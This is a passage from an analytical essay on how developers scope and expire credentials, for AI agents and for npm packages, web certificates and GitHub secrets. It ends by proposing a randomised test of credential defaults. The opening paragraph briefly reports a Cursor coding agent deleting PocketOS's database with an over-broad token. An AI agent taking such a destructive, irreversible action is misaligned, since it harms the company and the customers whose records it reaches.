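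Even a system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by date, and doesn't profile people. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably not have been high-risk, because managing a software company's test environment isn't a listed use. Yet its token gave it access to the records of every car-rental firm that PocketOS served.

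## What has changed developers' behaviour, and which explanation it supports

The EU's logging rules will not apply to most agents, so something else will have to change how developers limit and record them. The competing explanations suggest different remedies. If developers don't notice the risk, warnings should help. If platforms steer them towards broad credentials, a narrower default should change what they use. If the controls are too awkward for automated work, developers should adopt them once software handles the awkward steps. If developers benefit from skipping the limits, they will continue until someone forces them to stop.

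Companies have tried each of these remedies, nearly always on older kinds of software. A remedy's success doesn't by itself show why developers behaved as they did. A ban on permanent keys, for example, removes them whether developers were careless, hurried or poorly served. How developers acted when they still had a choice is more informative.

### Warnings before and after a leak

GitHub's push protection warns developers just as they are about to make a mistake. When someone uploads code, it scans for text in the format of a known kind of secret and blocks the upload if it finds any. The developer can then remove the secret or override the block.

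Paying GitHub customers could use push protection, which warns developers about secrets in their uploads, from April 2022, and by May 2023 they had prevented 17,000 potential leaks with it, according to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023). In February 2024 GitHub began switching it on by default for all uploads to public repositories (*Keeping secrets out of public repositories*, 2024). GitHub had detected over a million leaked secrets in public repositories in the first two months of that year, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub push protection now on by default for public repositories*. The two counts cover different groups of users, but the optional warning probably missed most of the people who needed it.

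The 17,000 prevented leaks fit the idea that developers don't notice the risk, since anyone knowingly taking a shortcut could have overridden the block. The share of developers who did override it would show how common that choice is, and GitHub lets organisations see how many secrets it blocked and how many their developers let through anyway (GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations*). Developers who override the default block also run little risk of being questioned, because doing so raises no alert unless the repository has its own protection switched on (GitHub's *About push protection*).

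Leaks continued after the change. Help Net Security reported over 10 million leaked secrets for 2022, and GitGuardian counted 28.65 million for 2025. People may have uploaded more code, and GitGuardian may have got better at finding secrets, so the increase doesn't show that the block failed. The block also covers only some kinds of secret. In June 2023, 97 of GitHub's 254 detectors could stop an upload, according to Security Boulevard's *GitHub's Default Push Protection* (2023), which compares GitHub unfavourably with GitGuardian's competing product. A key that the block keeps out of public view still has the same permissions and lifespan as before.

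Warnings after a leak seem to work well when the fix is easy. Developers removed most of the credentials written into agent skills after Chen and colleagues reported them. Unlike removing a line of code, revoking a key can break software that uses it. In GitGuardian's retest, most of the older leaked secrets still worked years later, though some of their owners may never have heard about the leak.

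Ignorance is a less likely explanation among the companies that issue certificates for websites, because their industry rules require them to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain circumstances. Issuers and browser makers agree these rules in the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) states that revocation "does not consistently occur as expected". In one case, Microsoft's certificate service missed a five-day deadline and warned that revoking could disrupt customers' businesses, because many still had to redeploy their software to pick up a new certificate (*Microsoft PKI Services*, Mozilla's Bugzilla). Microsoft knew about the problem and the deadline, but its customers couldn't replace the certificates fast enough, which supports the explanation that the controls are hard to use.

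Together with the earlier experiments on password storage and insecure AI suggestions, this suggests that warnings work when they concern the task at hand and the fix takes little effort, whereas general awareness of incidents was not associated with more care. None of those experiments involved the credentials an agent holds.

### npm ends its permanent tokens

npm, which GitHub owns, is the main public registry of JavaScript packages. A maintainer needs a credential to publish a new version, and a thief who steals it can put malicious code into every project that installs the package. For years many maintainers used "classic" tokens, which were long-lived and gave broad access to their accounts.

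In July 2025 npm introduced trusted publishing, which lets maintainers publish packages without storing a token (GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025)). The maintainer tells npm which automated workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service confirms its identity and npm accepts a short-lived credential for that job. GitHub had meant to let adoption "grow organically", but it turned to compulsory measures within months because attackers "are not waiting" (GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025)).

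| Date | What GitHub changed on npm |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | New publishing tokens last 7 days by default (previously 30) and 90 at most (previously unlimited) |
| 5 November 2025 | Maintainers can no longer create classic tokens, and existing publishing tokens expire by 3 February 2026 |
| 9 December 2025 | All classic tokens stop working, and logging in gives a two-hour session |
| 12 December 2025 | Sessions last 12 hours |
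| 18 February 2026 | Maintainers can set up trusted publishing for many packages at once |
| 6 April 2026 | Trusted publishing works with a third build service, CircleCI |
| 3 September 2026 | A package can have more than one trusted workflow |

If a maintainer used to replace a one-permission token yearly, the 90-day limit cuts its total from 8,760 permission-hours to 2,160. Keeping the seven-day default cuts it to 168.

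The complaints were mostly about extra work. Gooding (2026), in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*, reports Adam Jones's comments on the difficulties of maintaining many packages. Trusted publishing couldn't be used to publish a new package, and maintainers had to configure each package by hand on npm's website. Maintainers who used tokens instead had to paste each replacement into every repository separately, because personal GitHub accounts can't share a secret between repositories. Someone with 100 repositories and 90-day tokens would have to do this about 400 times a year. Other users had to log in again every two hours just to install private packages.

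GitHub relaxed its limits twice. It originally planned to limit tokens to seven days (GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*), but introduced a 90-day limit instead. It also lengthened the two-hour sessions three days after launching them. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) had acknowledged in September that frequent token replacement "can be challenging for automation workflows".

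Some maintainers kept older habits. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says they had to use workarounds or keep a long-lived token for releases that trusted publishing couldn't handle. GitHub also let automated jobs use tokens that skip two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity at login. Until July 2026, a thief could use one of these tokens to create more tokens or add a maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). GitHub plans to block direct publishing with these tokens starting in January 2027.

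These workarounds fit the explanation that the controls were hard to use, since maintainers kept old tokens for releases the new system couldn't handle. However, most of the harm from a stolen publishing token falls on people who install the package, and a maintainer who didn't want to spend time protecting them would also complain about practical difficulties. The two explanations lead to different predictions once the safer method becomes easy. If incentives are the main problem, maintainers should still avoid it.

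### What happened where the safer method worked

The best evidence on this comes from crates.io, the package registry for the Rust programming language. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled 26 packages there that had adopted trusted publishing. Of their 519 later releases, only 3 used a token. Eighteen of the 26 had also chosen to have the registry refuse tokens altogether. Developers who put speed or their own interests first would have had little reason to do that. But the sample is small, and maintainers who adopted trusted publishing early may care more about security than others do.

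Most developers did not adopt trusted publishing early. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, introduced it in April 2023. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used it, and it accounted for a little over 20% of files uploaded in the previous year (PyPI (2025)). Some of the other uploads may have come from build services that trusted publishing didn't support. Still, a maintainer whose token already works has no pressing reason to look for something better, which would slow adoption even if switching were easy.

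It is harder to tell how much npm's compulsion changed its maintainers' behaviour. Santos-Grueiro found provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built a release, on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. These figures cover packages that release regularly, and they don't compare behaviour before and after December 2025. A project can also produce provenance while publishing with a token.

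Provenance is nonetheless the closest these cases come to an improvement in audit logging. npm creates it automatically for trusted publishing, so a maintainer who only wanted to get rid of a token also gets a record that outsiders can check. The record identifies the workflow but not the person who decided to release, so it is only part of an audit trail. Still, developers are much more likely to have a record that comes with their credential than one they must build themselves and may never need.

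The safer method also changed what attackers had to steal. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases published with stolen credentials. Refusing tokens would have stopped the 20 releases that used only a stolen token, but none of the 21 in which the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account. Attackers also published 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages through the projects' own trusted workflows.

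One maintainer affected by npm's changes, Zhang, does work on agents. *From Deprecated npm Classic Tokens to OIDC Trusted Publishing* describes the cryptic errors Zhang hit in January 2026 while publishing an adapter for the coding agent Amp Code. Zhang switched to trusted publishing, so compulsion can change how an agent developer publishes software. The switch didn't affect the credentials the agent uses when it runs. Even for publishing, a token on a maintainer's laptop keeps working after the project's automated builds move to trusted publishing, unless the project also sets the registry to refuse tokens, according to Optimism's *Stop rotating npm tokens, delete them*.

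### Web certificates, where short lifetimes became normal

Browsers use a website's certificate to check that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, launched in 2015 with certificates that lasted 90 days. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, this was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough for people to renew by hand, which mattered because few automation tools existed yet.

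Short certificate lifetimes are now normal. In a June 2026 survey of a million leading websites, 77.4% of certificates were valid for 48 to 90 days and 14.7% for 201 to 398 days (*Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (2026)). Let's Encrypt's certificates are also free, so many site owners may have chosen them for the price and accepted the short lifetime. Other owners may not have made the choice themselves. *No domain left behind* (2016) found that more than 70% of the names with a Let's Encrypt certificate still had one after a year, and that most users were large hosting providers. When a hosting company sets up renewal for its customers, it changes the default for all of them, which supports the argument about platforms.

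The industry made short certificate lifetimes compulsory only after automation had become common. In April 2025, 25 certificate issuers and all 4 voting browser makers voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47, while 5 issuers abstained and none voted against. *Shorter certificates are coming* gives the steps as 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029. Maintainers of npm packages lost their classic tokens two months before they could set up trusted publishing in bulk. The order of events may explain much of the difference in complaints, though the certificate changes are not finished.

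Automation will probably cause some failures too. Many programs renew a certificate 30 days before it expires. A 45-day certificate would therefore be renewed after only 15 days, which a program might treat as an error and skip, letting the certificate lapse (webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13* (2026)). ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, expects most users with automatic renewal to need no changes (*From 90 to 45*). Let's Encrypt can also tell programs to renew immediately when it has to revoke certificates, and it rehearses this every year (Let's Encrypt (2026)). If the programs respond in time, revoking a certificate no longer takes the website down, which removes a major reason for delaying revocation.

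Automation may also reduce leaks. Palmer (2024), in *Why Certificate Lifecycle Automation Matters*, counted unexpired certificates whose secret keys had become public.

| Issuer | Unexpired certificates | With a public key leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | 56.1 million | 141 | 1 in 398,000 |
| Sectigo | 88.3 million | 170 | 1 in 520,000 |
| Let's Encrypt | 315.5 million | 161 | 1 in 1.96 million |
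| Google | 57.1 million | 0 | – |

Palmer attributes Let's Encrypt's lower rate to automation, which keeps people away from the keys. I don't think the comparison shows this. Certificates from the first two issuers could stay valid about four times as long, so their keys had that much longer to leak before the certificates expired and dropped out of the count. If keys leak at a steady rate, the difference in lifetime alone could produce most of the gap.

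Google's result is harder to explain that way, because its certificates mostly last 90 days too. At Let's Encrypt's rate, about 29 of Google's certificates would have had leaked keys. Palmer believes Google keeps most of the keys inside its cloud, where customers can't reach them. The result is better evidence for hiding secrets from the people and programs that use them, as a credential broker does for an agent.

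### Why agents are harder to automate

A website can renew its certificate without a person because the issuer has to check only that the website controls its domain. Software can prove this by, for example, placing a file on the site. Nearly every issuer can use the same protocol, and every certificate lets a website do the same thing, so nobody has to choose a scope. Browsers enforce expiry by warning visitors away from a site whose certificate has lapsed.

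Workload identity can make renewing an agent's credential just as simple if the agent does one job in one company's cloud. But certificates don't help developers decide whether a general-purpose coding agent may write to a second repository.

Agents also have no equivalent of the few browser makers that can enforce a limit across the whole web. A payment company can refuse keys older than 90 days, as npm does, but that doesn't limit the agent's key for the order system. A service that tightens its rules alone may also lose customers to a competitor. npm could impose its limits partly because maintainers would find it hard to move their packages and users elsewhere.

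The evidence on defaults is thinner than the evidence on automation. Railway's 48-hour delay protected its customers without requiring anything of them, so it can't show how developers respond to a safer default. npm's seven-day default is more informative, because maintainers can choose up to 90 days instead. GitHub could compare the lifetimes of tokens created just before and just after the default changed on 13 October 2025. If many of the earlier tokens lasted exactly 30 days and many of the later ones last exactly seven, people were accepting the default. However, the maximum lifetime changed on the same day, and maintainers were also thinking about recent attacks, so even a large shift wouldn't isolate the effect of the default.

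### A randomised test for new agent projects

A service that issues credentials to agents could separate these effects by randomly assigning each new customer a default scope and, independently, a default expiry date. Customers could still choose any scope or expiry date, and no default would be less safe than the present one.

| Scope selected at the start | Expiry selected at the start |
|---|---|
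| All permissions | None |
| All permissions, with a notice listing what the key could delete | Seven days, replaced by hand |
| Reading only | Seven days, renewed automatically |

If developers are unaware of the risk, the notice should lead many of them to narrow the scope. If they mostly accept the page's defaults, the notice should have little effect, and most of those who start with read-only access should keep it unless their agent needs more. If they are in a hurry, they might keep the narrow scope until the first refused call and then select every permission, including ones the agent never uses.

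If poor fit is the explanation, builders of single-purpose agents would keep narrow credentials, while builders of general-purpose agents would widen theirs repeatedly as new tasks came up. The comparison between manual and automatic renewal would show how much of the resistance to expiry comes from the work of renewing credentials. The incentives explanation needs a further test, because a developer who gains nothing from limits may behave just like one in a hurry. The service could offer a randomly chosen group a discount for keeping permissions narrow and see whether they do.

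After 90 days, the service would record each credential's scope and remaining life, the permissions the agent had used, and the calls the service had refused. It would also have to look for second keys, because a developer who left the seven-day token unchanged but also created a permanent one would count as a success if the service checked only the first. Adding up permission-hours across all the customer's keys would catch this, though the service couldn't see keys for other companies' systems.

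The test wouldn't have to be very large. If 50% of one group ended up with narrow credentials and 60% of another, about 390 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would need about 1,170 projects, and the same projects could serve for both draws. The service should assign whole companies to a group because colleagues copy each other's settings, but this would increase the number of projects needed. It should also analyse prototypes separately from agents that handle real customers' data, since a developer may sensibly leave a $20 test key without limits and replace it before launch.
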